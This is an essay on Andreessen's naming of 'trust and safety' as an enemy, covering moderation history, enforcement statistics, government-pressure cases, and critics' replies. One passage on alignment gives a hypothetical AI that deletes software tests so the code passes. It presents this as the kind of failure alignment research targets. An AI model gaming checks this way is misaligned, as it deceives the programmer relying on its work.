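# Trust and safety as an "enemy" in Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto

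## What the manifesto says and what trust and safety workers do

Marc Andreessen is an American software entrepreneur and investor who co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, in 1993 and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in 2009. He was on the board of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, when he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023. Near its end, he lists names for what he considers a long campaign against technology, including "trust and safety". Companies that run online services use that phrase for the work of protecting their users from abuse by writing and enforcing rules, hearing appeals and investigating incidents. Content moderation, the part the public knows best, is deciding which posts, accounts or messages to remove, limit or leave alone.

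### The manifesto and its list of enemies

The manifesto has about 5,200 words in 15 parts, and Fortune (2023) counted the phrase "We believe" 113 times. Andreessen argues that everything good depends on economic growth, that technology is the only lasting source of growth, and that free markets are the best way to get technology. He calls people who hold this view techno-optimists. He writes that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and much else, so people will die if it is slowed down, and that letting such preventable deaths happen is "a form of murder". On 1 January 2026, his firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a podcast episode from October 2023 in which the firm's two founders discuss the manifesto.

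Trust and safety appears in the section titled "The Enemy". Andreessen opens the section by saying that the enemies "are not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He then says that society has undergone a "mass demoralization campaign for six decades" and lists twelve names for it. Four concern the environment and growth: "sustainability", "de-growth", "the limits of growth" and the United Nations' "Sustainable Development Goals". Three concern the conduct of companies: "social responsibility", "stakeholder capitalism" and "ESG", which stands for environmental, social and governance standards in investing. The other five concern handling danger: "trust and safety", "existential risk", "risk management", "tech ethics" and "Precautionary Principle".

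Trust and safety appears only there in the manifesto, and Andreessen gives no argument against it. He spends a paragraph on the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers have shown it to be safe. He blames it for blocking nuclear power and calls it "deeply immoral". Readers have to infer his objection to trust and safety from nearby claims. One is that the campaign rests on "zombie ideas", many of which he says derive from Communism. Some lines later, he names "speech control and thought control" as a separate enemy and says that people are using Orwell's *1984* as an instruction manual. This second charge fits content moderation far better than the first. Andreessen does not make that connection in the manifesto, but he had made it four months earlier in an essay on AI.

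Towards the end of the section, Andreessen turns to the people who hold the bad ideas. He writes that they are "captured" and suffer from ressentiment, a term associated with Nietzsche, which he explains as a brew of resentment, bitterness and rage that gives them mistaken values. Strictly read, this is consistent with his assurance that the enemies are not people, since a captured person need not be a bad person, and he says he wants to help such people out of their "self-imposed labyrinth of pain". But the diagnosis shifts the dispute from people's reasons to their state of mind. If a moderator thinks a platform should take down an advertisement because it is a scam, others can check her reason. Attributing her belief to ressentiment leaves that reason unexamined. The diagnosis is not neutral either, since Andreessen earlier lists "an absolute rejection of resentment" among the values of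 techno-optimists. The distinction between ideas and people remains in the wording but makes little difference. VentureBeat's *Marc Andreessen publishes Techno-Optimist Manifesto, names enemies including ESG, trust and safety* had him singling out trust and safety "teams", a word he does not use in the list.

Axios offered a more generous reading the day after publication, in *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). It suggested that the quotation marks seem to signal that the concepts are fine but that companies and governments have taken them too far. In support, Axios pointed out that a16z has a written code of ethics and that Meta, on whose board Andreessen served, employed a large trust and safety workforce. This is a plausible guess about what Andreessen would accept in practice, but it fits the text poorly. He puts the same quotation marks around "Precautionary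 Principle", which he wants to jettison "with extreme prejudice", and he calls the ideas behind the campaign "disastrous then and now", which implies that they were never sound. The simpler explanation is that he introduces the list as a set of "varying names", and writers put names in quotation marks. The manifesto doesn't settle whether something close to the Axios reading is still true, namely that he objects to what companies do under the name of trust and safety but not to catching fraudsters.

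### Where the profession came from

Trust and safety has no agreed definition. *Scaling Trust on the Web* (Atlantic Council, 2023) lists three competing definitions that experts use: the teams at internet companies that protect users from harmful and unwanted experiences, the study of how people abuse the internet to hurt one another, and the practices by which digital services manage the risks of content and conduct. The third comes from the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry group. The full definition, which Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte (2025) quote in *Trust and Safety's Blindspots*, also includes advocating for users' rights and protecting "brand safety", which means keeping ads away from content that would embarrass the advertisers.

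Trust and safety work is older than its name, and Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan, in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology*, trace it to the beginning of networked communication. At first users did much of it themselves. According to Nieman Lab, the administrators of Usenet, a network of text discussion groups, left obvious spam in place and gave each user tools to block it, and a model inspired by customer service replaced such arrangements only between 1995 and 2005. Ethan Zuckerman helped build Tripod, an early web host where members of the public could publish their own pages. In *Governance, not moderation*, Zuckerman (2022) recalled that the staff treated pages that broke the terms of service as a customer-service matter because that "seemed like the easiest model to emulate".

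This history supports Andreessen's case better than his remark about Communism does. He praises "local knowledge" and distrusts decisions made at the centre, and the customer-service model did move decisions about speech from users to a central staff. By Zuckerman's account, though, the people who made the change were improvising under the pressure of growth and had no theory about how society should run.

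The term "trust and safety" came from commerce. According to the article *Trust and safety* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the auction site eBay used it in a 1999 press release for its SafeHarbor programme, which offered escrow and customer support. The Trust & Safety Professional Association, the field's membership body, dates the term's emergence to 1999–2010. Its *Introduction to Trust & Safety* explains that "trust" referred to trust among eBay's users and in the company, and "safety" to keeping those users safe. When PayPal (2003) announced fraud protection for people who bought on eBay, its marketing chief credited the company's "world-class trust and safety capabilities".

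The campaign Andreessen describes would have begun around 1963, six decades before the manifesto. The phrase "trust and safety" was about 24 years old when he listed it, and even the policing of online spaces goes back only to the 1980s or somewhat earlier, according to an estimate cited by Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte. Andreessen could still be right, since he speaks of varying names and a long campaign could adopt a new one, but the dates make it doubtful that trust and safety grew out of a campaign that old. A company that holds a buyer's money until the goods arrive helps strangers trade, and Andreessen's own description of a free market, earlier in the manifesto, begins with a "willing buyer" who meets a willing seller.

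Social networks built their teams later. Danielle Citron, a law professor who has advised several of the companies, described the early years in an interview that Jackson (2025) published as *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future*. In early 2009, Del Harvey was nearly alone in dealing with abuse at Twitter, which cared mainly about spam, impersonation and copyright. Substantial funding and formal rules came around 2014, after a wave of harassment against women in the games industry and the online publication of celebrities' private nude photographs. Citron said advertisers did not want their ads next to rape threats. By the mid-2010s, the biggest companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing this work, according to Citron and Waldman's *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*.

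Governments also contributed to this. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 freed online services from liability for what their users post and let them moderate it. TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* adds that many companies set up their teams partly to comply with other laws, such as copyright law. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires much of what companies used to do voluntarily. A critic of state power could fairly point to the DSA, though it is much newer than the profession.

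The professional association TSPA and a sister foundation for research began in 2020. The industry partnership followed in February 2021, and a scholarly journal started the same year. Citron and Waldman describe a professional organisation with more than 2,000 members, but also a field that has been losing staff and turning towards legal paperwork.

### One post, from report to appeal

Suppose a user in the European Union reports a post on a large social network as hateful. A case-management system puts the report in a queue and gives it a priority. For other kinds of content, software may act before anyone complains. Hash-matching programs compare an uploaded picture's digital fingerprint with those of known child abuse images, and trained classifiers look for suspicious text, images or patterns of behaviour.

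If the report needs human judgement, it goes to a reviewer, who often works for an outsourcing firm in Southeast Asia, Eastern Europe or Latin America. The reviewer applies the public rules using more detailed internal instructions, which companies usually keep confidential. On some platforms the reviewer must also consider how people in that culture would take the words and what the author intended, since an insult quoted to condemn it looks much like one meant to offend.

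Besides removing a post, a trust and safety worker can put a warning screen over it, label it, show it to fewer people or block some of the author's features. For each restriction, the DSA requires the platform to send the author a "statement of reasons" explaining what it did and why. These statements can cover removal, disabled access, demotion in the feed or an age limit, as Maynard explains in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*. Online platforms must also file them in a public database.

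The author can then appeal to the platform. Under *Hateful Conduct*, Meta allows appeals except where there are extreme safety concerns, and it restores posts that it removed by mistake. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports that platforms across the EU reversed nearly 50 million moderation decisions in two years under the DSA. A user who loses that appeal can go to an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, over half of them eligible. Where its staff could review the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time overall, and 52% of the time where the platform had removed something. These rates don't measure how often moderation is wrong in general, because people dispute only the decisions that bother them.

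Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that enforcement precision, the company's measure of over-enforcement, was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June, so roughly eight or nine in a hundred enforcement actions were mistakes. In March, Meta had given a more flattering figure in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, saying it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced on the two services in a quarter. Both figures can be true, because the second compares mistakes with everything posted, most of which moderators never touch. Meta counts that content in the hundreds of billions of pieces. If it wrongly removed 0.05% of 200 billion pieces, it would have made 100 million mistakes.

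### What moderators act on

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* is the largest source of figures on how much of this work concerns speech that reasonable people disagree about. In the six months to late August 2026, 365 platforms submitted 3.71 billion statements of reasons, or about 20 million a day, and software alone made 42% of the decisions. It would be wrong to quote that total as a measure of censorship, because two of the three most common grounds were unsafe or prohibited products and missing consumer information (the other was a catch-all for breaches of a platform's own terms). Maynard, who republishes the data in condensed form in *EU DSA*, finds that a few marketplaces dominate the volume, with Google Shopping alone delisting hundreds of millions of products a month.

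Getting a more detailed picture requires a platform that counts everything in the same unit. Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, does this for each country. Its *India* (2026) lists 133,544 enforcements for February 2026.

| Reason | Enforcements | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88,443 | 66% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 30,700 | 23% |
| Drugs, weapons and other regulated goods | 4,970 | 3.7% |
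| Harassment and bullying | 3,625 | 2.7% |
| Spam | 3,050 | 2.3% |
| Threats, self-harm, terrorism and impersonation | 2,119 | 1.6% |
| Hate speech | 617 | 0.5% |
| False information | 19 | 0.01% |

Political arguments about moderation are usually about hate speech and false information, which together make up about one enforcement in 200. These figures cover one app in one country in one month, and an app for private pictures and messages will produce more nudity and fewer political arguments than a public network. The median time from detection to final action on hate speech was 1.2 minutes, which leaves little time to consider context.

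Meta's figures show a different mix, led by fraud. The company reported in March that in 2025 it removed over 159 million scam advertisements, 92% of them before anyone reported them, and 10.9 million accounts it linked to scam centres. In the last quarter of that year it acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook, according to Meta (2026), its report under the EU's disinformation code. In the same quarter Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house, more than 2 million of them about photos and videos that people had shared or re-shared.

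Adding these numbers up would not show what share is speech. A spammer with a script can register a million accounts, and each counts as one removal. A disputed post about an election also counts as one, even if it occupies a policy team for a week. The reports to the clearing house are not removals. Meta tries to avoid part of the problem by estimating prevalence, the share of all content views that are views of rule-breaking content. Meta put this at 0.20% to 0.21% for violent and graphic material on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. An advantage of this measure is that a fake account nobody saw adds nothing to it. But it depends on what the company's rules forbid, so it can fall when the rules loosen.

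Disputed speech makes up a much larger share of what people and governments ask platforms to act on than of what platforms do act on. In the period that Meta's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) covers, EU member states sent Facebook 1,965 orders against illegal content, of which 407 concerned fraud and scams, 391 hateful conduct, and none misinformation. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, received very few notices of illegal content on the site under the DSA in the second half of 2025, but 32% of them concerned hate speech and 1% spam. Most users who see spam probably do not bother to file a legal notice about it.

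Even a small share would not answer the complaint about speech control, since one enforcement in 200 is still a great many posts on a large service. Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte, who run a centre for the study of free expression at the University of Palermo in Argentina, think that trust and safety leans "towards safety and against freedom". They argue that companies forbid much more speech than the law requires and write their rules so vaguely that users often cannot tell why a post disappeared. Their view of the effect is close to Andreessen's, but they attribute it to legal risk and to companies' desire to please advertisers and keep a mainstream audience.

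## Andreessen's argument, from social media to AI

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay a16z published in June 2023, Andreessen blames governments and activists for excessive moderation. He goes through five common fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last, and adds his own fear that China will get ahead. He discusses trust and safety in response to the second fear, that AI will ruin society by producing hate speech and misinformation. He writes that he had a "front row seat" to the same dispute during the social media "trust and safety" wars.

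### The argument in five steps

Andreessen does not number his claims, but his reasoning runs like this:

1. Some limits on speech are justified. Every country outlaws some content, and nearly every society rejects child pornography and incitement to violence. Any service that carries or generates speech will therefore restrict some of it.
2. Restrictions widen. Once a framework exists for restricting even "egregiously terrible content", government agencies, pressure groups and other organisations demand ever more censorship. The slippery slope "is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability".
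3. A narrow group sets the rules. The supporters of trust and safety and of AI alignment cluster among "American coastal elites", and most people in the world do not share their ideology.
4. The same demands have now reached AI. Worries about hate speech and misinformation have moved over from social media under the name "AI alignment".
5. AI is likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so the fight over what it may say matters far more than the fight over social media did.

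He concludes that nobody should let the "thought police" suppress AI.

### How slippery the slope is

The first two claims are in tension. If every service must restrict something, and every framework of restriction widens without end, then no service can avoid ever-wider restrictions, including any that Andreessen might design. So the argument can't be a reason for having no framework at all. His examples of innocent-looking beginnings are a ban on one hurtful word and a ban on an obviously false claim such as "the Pope is dead". Neither the word nor the claim is a crime or a universal taboo, so perhaps, on a more charitable reading, he would have platforms restrict only crimes and near-universal taboos. That position is coherent, but a platform that adopted it would have to allow a great deal of spam and lawful pornography.

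Andreessen also infers that restrictions will widen because people will keep demanding more of them. Agencies and activists may well always ask for more, but whether restrictions widen depends on how often companies agree.

A single service that restricted some content and went no further, or that narrowed its rules, would disprove Andreessen's claim that the slope is inevitable. Twitter and Meta have both loosened their rules since he wrote, and he partly concedes the point when he says that the trend in social media has continued "with only certain exceptions". He could make the weaker claim that the slope is likely unless somebody pushes back hard, which is more plausible but much harder to test. A researcher would have to follow many services for years, record what each one forbade and which outside requests it granted, and then check whether services that adopted one contested rule went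 on to adopt the next sooner than similar services that hadn't. Without that comparison, the researcher could mistake a response to events for a slope. For example, a platform might ban false claims about vaccines because a pandemic has started, and not because it banned slurs five years earlier.

Andreessen offers no evidence of this kind, and for AI he offers none at all. Fortune (2023) noted that he gave no specific example of AI censorship that had gone too far.

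### The evidence of government pressure

Better evidence for his account of social media appeared a year later. On 26 August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee. According to PBS's *Zuckerberg says the White House pressured Facebook to ‘censor’ some COVID-19 content* (2024), he said that senior officials in the Biden administration had "repeatedly pressured" the company for months to take down COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong and regretted that Meta had not been more outspoken about it. The White House answered that it had encouraged responsible action in a deadly pandemic and that companies should make "independent choices" about what they present. The mention of satire matters because officials who start with dangerous medical falsehoods and go on to complain about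 jokes have moved some way down the slippery slope Andreessen describes.

Other parts of the letter count against inevitability. Zuckerberg wrote that officials "expressed a lot of frustration" when Meta disagreed with them, so Meta sometimes refused. He also accepted that the decision to remove content was Meta's own, as Bloomberg Government's *Zuckerberg Says White House ‘Pressured’ Meta to Pull Covid Posts* (2024) noted. Facebook's policy head in Australia said that the company removed over 14 million pieces of COVID-19 misinformation between March and December 2020 (Information Age, 2024). The pressure Zuckerberg describes can't explain those removals because it came in 2021, after Joe Biden took office.

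Zuckerberg had a political interest in what he wrote. He sent the letter to Jordan, an ally of Donald Trump, ten weeks before the presidential election, when he had been trying to improve his standing with conservatives. The letter is also not independent support for Andreessen's account, because Andreessen sat on Meta's board. Still, it was embarrassing for Zuckerberg to admit that his company gave in to pressure, and the White House did not deny having applied it.

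The letter also describes a second episode, which involved no threat. The FBI warned Meta that Russia might be planning a disinformation campaign against the Biden family, and Facebook then temporarily demoted a news story about a laptop belonging to Biden's son Hunter. The story turned out not to be Russian disinformation, and Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook should not have demoted it. If a warning alone can lead a platform to demote a story, a ban on government threats would solve only part of the problem.

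The courts examined the same period without settling whether the officials had broken the law. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials. The district judge saw a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign", a phrase Justice Alito (2024) quoted at the start of his dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri*. An appeals court agreed that officials had coerced or "significantly encouraged" the platforms, and ruled that this made the platforms' decisions acts of the state. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) because the plaintiffs lacked standing. To sue in a federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would remedy. Because these plaintiffs wanted to prevent future pressure, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least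 one of them in response to a defendant's actions. The majority held that they had not.

The majority did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment, so it is wrong to cite the case as clearing the Biden administration or as proof of a censorship campaign. But to decide on standing, the justices had to examine what caused the platforms to restrict posts, and their findings bear on Andreessen's slippery-slope argument. The majority found that the government had played a role in at least some moderation choices. It also found that the platforms had their own incentives, often used their own judgement, and had begun to restrict the plaintiffs' COVID-19 posts before the communications at issue started. Jill Hines, a healthcare activist, had the best case of the plaintiffs, but Facebook had acted against her before almost all of its contacts with the White House and the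 Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

Part of this history fits Andreessen's account well. The platforms already had rules against false or misleading content, they applied them to a new subject when the pandemic came, and officials then asked for more. He was wrong to suggest that this cycle runs "apparently forever", since the intense contacts between officials and platforms in 2021 had largely died down by 2022. Yet the platforms kept enforcing their COVID-19 rules while the government was winding down its own pandemic measures. It seems to me that the potential for restrictions to outlast the pressure and the emergency behind them is a better reason for caution than the idea that they inevitably grow.

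Two settlements followed under the Trump administration. In March 2026 the Justice Department agreed to a consent decree (a court-enforced settlement) with Missouri, Louisiana and the other plaintiffs. According to the Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*, the Surgeon General, the CDC and the federal cybersecurity agency may not threaten to punish social media companies for failing to remove or reduce protected speech, and may not "unilaterally direct or veto" moderation decisions. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree* (2026) adds that officials may still pass on information and say that posts are wrong. The decree does not bind the FBI, so it would not have covered the warning that preceded the laptop episode.

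Accounts of the decree's scope differ. The First Amendment Encyclopedia calls the ban permanent, while Particle News reports that it lasts ten years, protects only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and the official posts of the two states, and includes no admission of wrongdoing. In May the Justice Department (2026) also settled *Berenson v. Biden*, a suit alleging that the Biden administration induced Twitter to suppress an American's speech. Its officials accused their predecessors of "blatant viewpoint discrimination". Because the government agreed with the plaintiffs about its predecessor's conduct, it had little reason to test their evidence, so the settlements add little to the factual record. All of these cases were civil. Andreessen had written that the demands for censorship extend to "nakedly felony crimes", but he named no offence.

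### Who wants the rules

The claim that a small American elite sets the rules was true in the early years, when staff at a few US companies wrote rules for much of the world. It is less true today because European law shapes so much of trust and safety work. Andreessen cites no survey showing that most people disagree with the rules, and those who do could want either stricter or looser ones, since many countries restrict more speech than the United States does.

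One of Andreessen's own anecdotes suggests that customers may also want cautious chatbots. Hot Air (2024) reports that he complained to a professor at one of the AI companies about chatbots that give people "patronizing moral lectures". The professor replied that his undergraduates liked this and expected technology to work that way. This is one remark about some students, but if customers want a cautious chatbot, a company can build one without activists asking for it.

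### Three questions under the name of alignment

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied to the essay that Andreessen conflates worries about misaligned AI with trust and safety. The objection is easiest to see with three questions kept apart:

- **What may a model say?** A company might stop its chatbot from telling jokes about a religion.
- **What may people use it for?** A company might close the account of a gang that uses its model to write fraudulent emails.
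- **Does it do what its makers intend?** A programmer might ask an AI system to repair some software so that it passes its tests, and the system might delete the tests.

Andreessen's comparison with social media works best for limits on what a model may say. The case for worrying about these limits is in one way stronger than it is for social media, because a user can notice that a post has vanished but can't easily see what a company has trained a model to leave out. It is weaker in another way, because a moderator who removes a post silences the person who wrote it, whereas a company that limits its chatbot is deciding what its own product will say.

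The comparison barely applies to the deleted tests. Nobody's opinion is at stake, since the programmer would be just as annoyed whatever her politics. Yet preventing this kind of failure is what AI researchers usually mean by alignment. Andreessen says that people worried about societal harms have taken over the term, while those who fear that AI will kill everyone used to call their subject "AI safety". Even if he is right about how the vocabulary changed, an objection to speech codes does not answer the older worry.

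He gives a separate answer to it earlier in the essay. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", because AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. But a system can do something its makers did not intend without being alive or wanting anything. He also can't use people's control of AI as a premise, because whether they will keep it is the question in dispute. His prediction that AI will become the control layer for everything makes the problem more serious, because if AI runs hospitals and schools, it matters a great deal whether it does what people meant it to do.

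One can make this kind of objection without being hostile to technology. In Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, another venture investor accepts every benefit Andreessen lists but faults him for dismissing the safety risks.

The three questions do overlap, because a company or government that can reliably make a model do as intended can also make it follow a party line. Andreessen warns in the same essay that China's rulers see AI as a tool for controlling their population, and they would need well-aligned models for that. Progress on alignment could therefore help censors, but this doesn't show that the people working on alignment are censors.

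### The risk he accepts

Andreessen agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and he proposes two remedies. The first is existing law, which already makes it a crime to hack the Pentagon, steal from a bank or make a bioweapon. If someone finds a new bad use, "we ban that use". The second is defensive technology. He wants AI used for cyberdefence, biological defence and hunting terrorists, and he wants systems that let people prove with cryptographic signatures that they and their videos are real.

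Much of Andreessen's remedy is work that trust and safety teams do. When Meta's software catches a scam advertisement before anyone reports it, or a hash-matching program recognises a known picture of child abuse, a company is using defensive technology against people who break the law. Prosecution can't replace that work, because the company often sees the fraud first and the fraudster may live in a country whose police will not act. An AI company that wants to stop customers from writing malware has to do similar work, looking for signs of it, judging doubtful cases and closing accounts. Trust and safety teams go beyond Andreessen's remedy when they enforce rules against lawful speech, and when they do so without a court.

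Andreessen's slippery-slope argument also applies to his own remedy. A law that bans bad uses of AI is a framework for restriction, and agencies and activists could demand that legislators keep extending it. He could answer that legislatures debate in public and courts can strike down a bad law, while a platform can change its rules overnight. That is a fair answer, but it implies that how far a restriction spreads depends on the checks around it, and moderation can have checks too, such as published reasons and outside appeals.

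### What he has said since

At Stanford in 2024, Andreessen made a narrower complaint. According to WIRED, he said that companies may set rules for their own services, as Disneyland does for its visitors, and that the danger is a few firms "conjoined" with government. On this version, a trust and safety team at one company among many is not an enemy, because users who dislike its rules can go elsewhere. The problem arises when they have no alternative or when officials help set the rules. Zuckerberg's letter and the findings in *Murthy* support this complaint much better than they support the claim of an inevitable slippery slope. But the complaint is partly about the size of companies like Meta, and neither the essay nor the manifesto presents it that way.

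By December 2024 he was using stronger language about AI, telling the interviewer Bari Weiss that it had been a "censorship machine" from the beginning. Her programme's post, which Hot Air reproduced, quotes him calling this "a thousand times more dangerous" than what had happened on social media, while The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* gives the figure as a million. His reasoning again relied on the idea of AI as a control layer. UnHerd (2024) quotes him fearing a world where "everything is controlled by an AI that's been programmed to lie", but admitting that this "hasn't rolled all the way out yet".

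In another interview, which Mind Matters quotes, he said he had expected Biden administration officials or their "adjuncts" to keep AI free of hate speech and misinformation, which to him meant that it would be "completely politically controlled". He was extrapolating from how regulators had treated cryptocurrency companies, and he did not point to an AI rule that anyone had imposed.

In 2026 he was still arguing that AI's benefits will far outweigh its harms. According to the summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), he called the long-term effects overwhelmingly positive despite growing public fear of automation and surveillance. The summary describes AI as a universal layer of "cognitive augmentation", which is more benign than the layer he warned about in 2023. The two descriptions are compatible because he has always held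 that AI helps people as long as nobody captures it. His position on AI safety has therefore hardly changed, although his position on moderation shifted at Stanford, where he allowed for private rules.

Andreessen's politics have drawn a different criticism. In July 2024 he and Horowitz said they supported Trump because they would back any candidate who supported their "little tech" agenda. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) argues that Trump has since turned to shutting AI down and that the two investors had wanted access and power all along. Their motives don't determine whether Andreessen's argument is right. But a fear of companies joined with government should apply whichever party is in power, and Zuckerberg's letter states that standard more clearly than Andreessen has, saying that Meta should not yield to pressure "from any administration in either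 direction".

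## Replies from trust and safety workers and their defenders

Few of the people who answered the manifesto by name worked in trust and safety. WIRED reported both public and quiet criticism from people in the field, including at Meta. But the early critics VentureBeat quoted were a technology entrepreneur, an NBC reporter and a Stanford researcher. The fullest reply came from Mike Masnick, who runs the technology policy site Techdirt and follows the field as a commentator. He disclosed that Andreessen had once given the site a small sum to help fight a lawsuit and had later blocked him on Twitter.

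Practitioners have mostly defended their profession without mentioning Andreessen. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, who had briefed Andreessen on this kind of work, is an exception.

### What the work is for

In September 2017 Stamos told Andreessen and the other members of the Facebook board's audit committee that a Russian organisation had used hundreds of fake accounts and about $100,000 of advertising during the 2016 US election. *Fighting the Forever War*, a draft textbook by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn for a Stanford course, says in a footnote that this happened well before Andreessen's "political turn against trust and safety". Stamos remembers him supporting the investigation and the company's wider "integrity efforts".

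This is one man's memory of someone who has since become an opponent. If it is right, Andreessen knew what the work involved and approved of at least some of it. He could answer that exposing a foreign government's fake accounts is different from judging what real people say, or that he changed his mind after watching what came next, as his remark about a "front row seat" roughly implies. The second answer is hard to reconcile with the manifesto, which describes the ideas behind trust and safety as disastrous from the start.

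The textbook defines trust and safety as preventing harm from the technically correct use of a product. For example, a service can store and deliver a threat perfectly and still leave the recipient worse off. A hacker tricking a database into giving up private information is a problem of information security instead, because the system has failed. On this definition, trust and safety deals with how people use a product that works as its engineers intended, so it isn't opposed to technology. Masnick writes in Techdirt that a large share of trust and safety workers came from human rights and free speech work, and that many joined because they believe in the internet.

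A techno-optimist can grant all of this, since the manifesto says its enemies are not bad people, and still point out that the definition covers what he objects to. The harm from a scam is lost money, which anyone can check, but the harm from an opinion lies in what readers come to think or feel, and somebody has to decide whether that counts. Stamos and his co-authors list hate speech and disinformation as forms of abuse alongside harassment and the sexual abuse of children. The reply therefore works against the charge that trust and safety is a campaign against technology, but much less well against the charge of speech control, even though disputed speech is a small part of what moderators act on.

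### Book clubs and Disneyland

Masnick's second argument is that every group has rules, from city council meetings to homeowners' associations and book clubs, and that people choose the services whose rules suit them. US law largely allows platforms to set their own rules. As Stamos and colleagues explain, the First Amendment protects a platform's decisions about what to host, much as it protects an editor's. In 1995, a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's allegedly defamatory post because it moderated its boards. To avoid liability, a service had to moderate perfectly or not at all, until Section 230 removed that dilemma a year later.

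Andreessen conceded most of this at Stanford when he compared a company's rules to Disneyland's. The remaining dispute is over his exception for a few dominant firms working with government, and he has two decent replies on that point.

A member who dislikes a book club's rules can start another club with the same friends, but someone who leaves a large social network usually loses her audience. The textbook allows for this by reserving "freedom of speech" for freedom from government action and using "freedom of expression" for an ideal that private companies can also uphold or fail to uphold. A defender of moderation can therefore deny that it is censorship in the legal sense and still admit that it restricts expression.

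The other is that a company's rule may really come from the state. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which took full effect in 2018, gave social media companies 24 hours to remove "manifestly illegal" speech or face heavy fines, and the companies enforced it through their ordinary moderation systems. Turkish lawmakers cited it as inspiration for their own law. Stamos and his co-authors add that companies saw benefits in leaving a difficult balancing act to lawmakers, and have deferred to governments more since then. This is better evidence for Andreessen's worry than anything in his essay. But legislators made the demand, and the companies fought the German law before they gave in.

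Leaving would be harder still if AI came to run hospitals and schools, as Andreessen predicts. A patient can't change health systems as easily as she changes apps, so the comparison with Disneyland would no longer hold. But the problem would be the public service's dependence on one company's AI, and a government could address that by using several suppliers while keeping safeguards against misuse.

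### Nuclear power and the cost of carelessness

The third reply accepts Andreessen's goal but disputes his means. Masnick calls himself a techno-optimist and agrees with 60 to 70% of what Andreessen says, including that new ideas drive growth. In Techdirt's December 2023 *New Year's Message*, he argues that people who want technology sooner should want companies to be careful from the start. When a company deploys something carelessly and people get hurt, he says, the public turns against it, and governments impose restrictions that delay the technology far more than a little early thought would have. By the same reasoning, good trust and safety work on platforms keeps governments from taking control through regulation.

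Masnick takes his main example, nuclear power, from Andreessen. He writes that blaming the precautionary principle for the industry's decline "gets everything backwards", because careless early deployment and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led to the excessive caution. He thinks there would be much more nuclear power today if the industry had avoided meltdowns.

An anonymous reader objected below the post that the expensive US nuclear rules came before the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. The reader traces the rules to about 1970, when a new environmental law let opponents hold up large projects in court for years, and also blames a policy of keeping radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable. By this account, the cost of nuclear plants had been falling quickly until about 1970 and rose sharply afterwards. The reader adds that the coal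 plants that kept running in place of nuclear ones killed far more people than the accidents did, which is the manifesto's point about the deaths that delay causes.

The dates rule out these two accidents as the origin of costly regulation in the United States, but the accidents may still have mattered. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum the year after Chernobyl. So Masnick could still make the weaker claim that an accident can harden existing opposition. But the American history also suggests that strict rules can come from fear of accidents that haven't happened yet. If so, a careful company may be regulated heavily anyway, which is a serious problem for his advice.

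The history of social media is no easier to interpret. The largest companies had built big safety teams by the mid-2010s, and the German and European laws still followed. Masnick could say that the teams came too late or had too little power. That may be true, but if every new law counts as proof that companies took too little care, no history could count against his argument. Andreessen's slippery-slope argument has the same flaw, because he can treat every new law as proof that concessions invite more demands.

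Masnick is also unfair to say that Andreessen would "just ignore the bad", since Andreessen's June 2023 essay proposes remedies for the misuse of AI. Gary Marcus, who founded two AI companies, put the disagreement more carefully. Fortune (2023) quotes him saying that he is a techno-optimist too, and that optimism means working on the risks instead of treating the people who see them as the enemy. Marcus and Andreessen both want somebody to deal with misuse, but they disagree about whether the people already doing so are helping.

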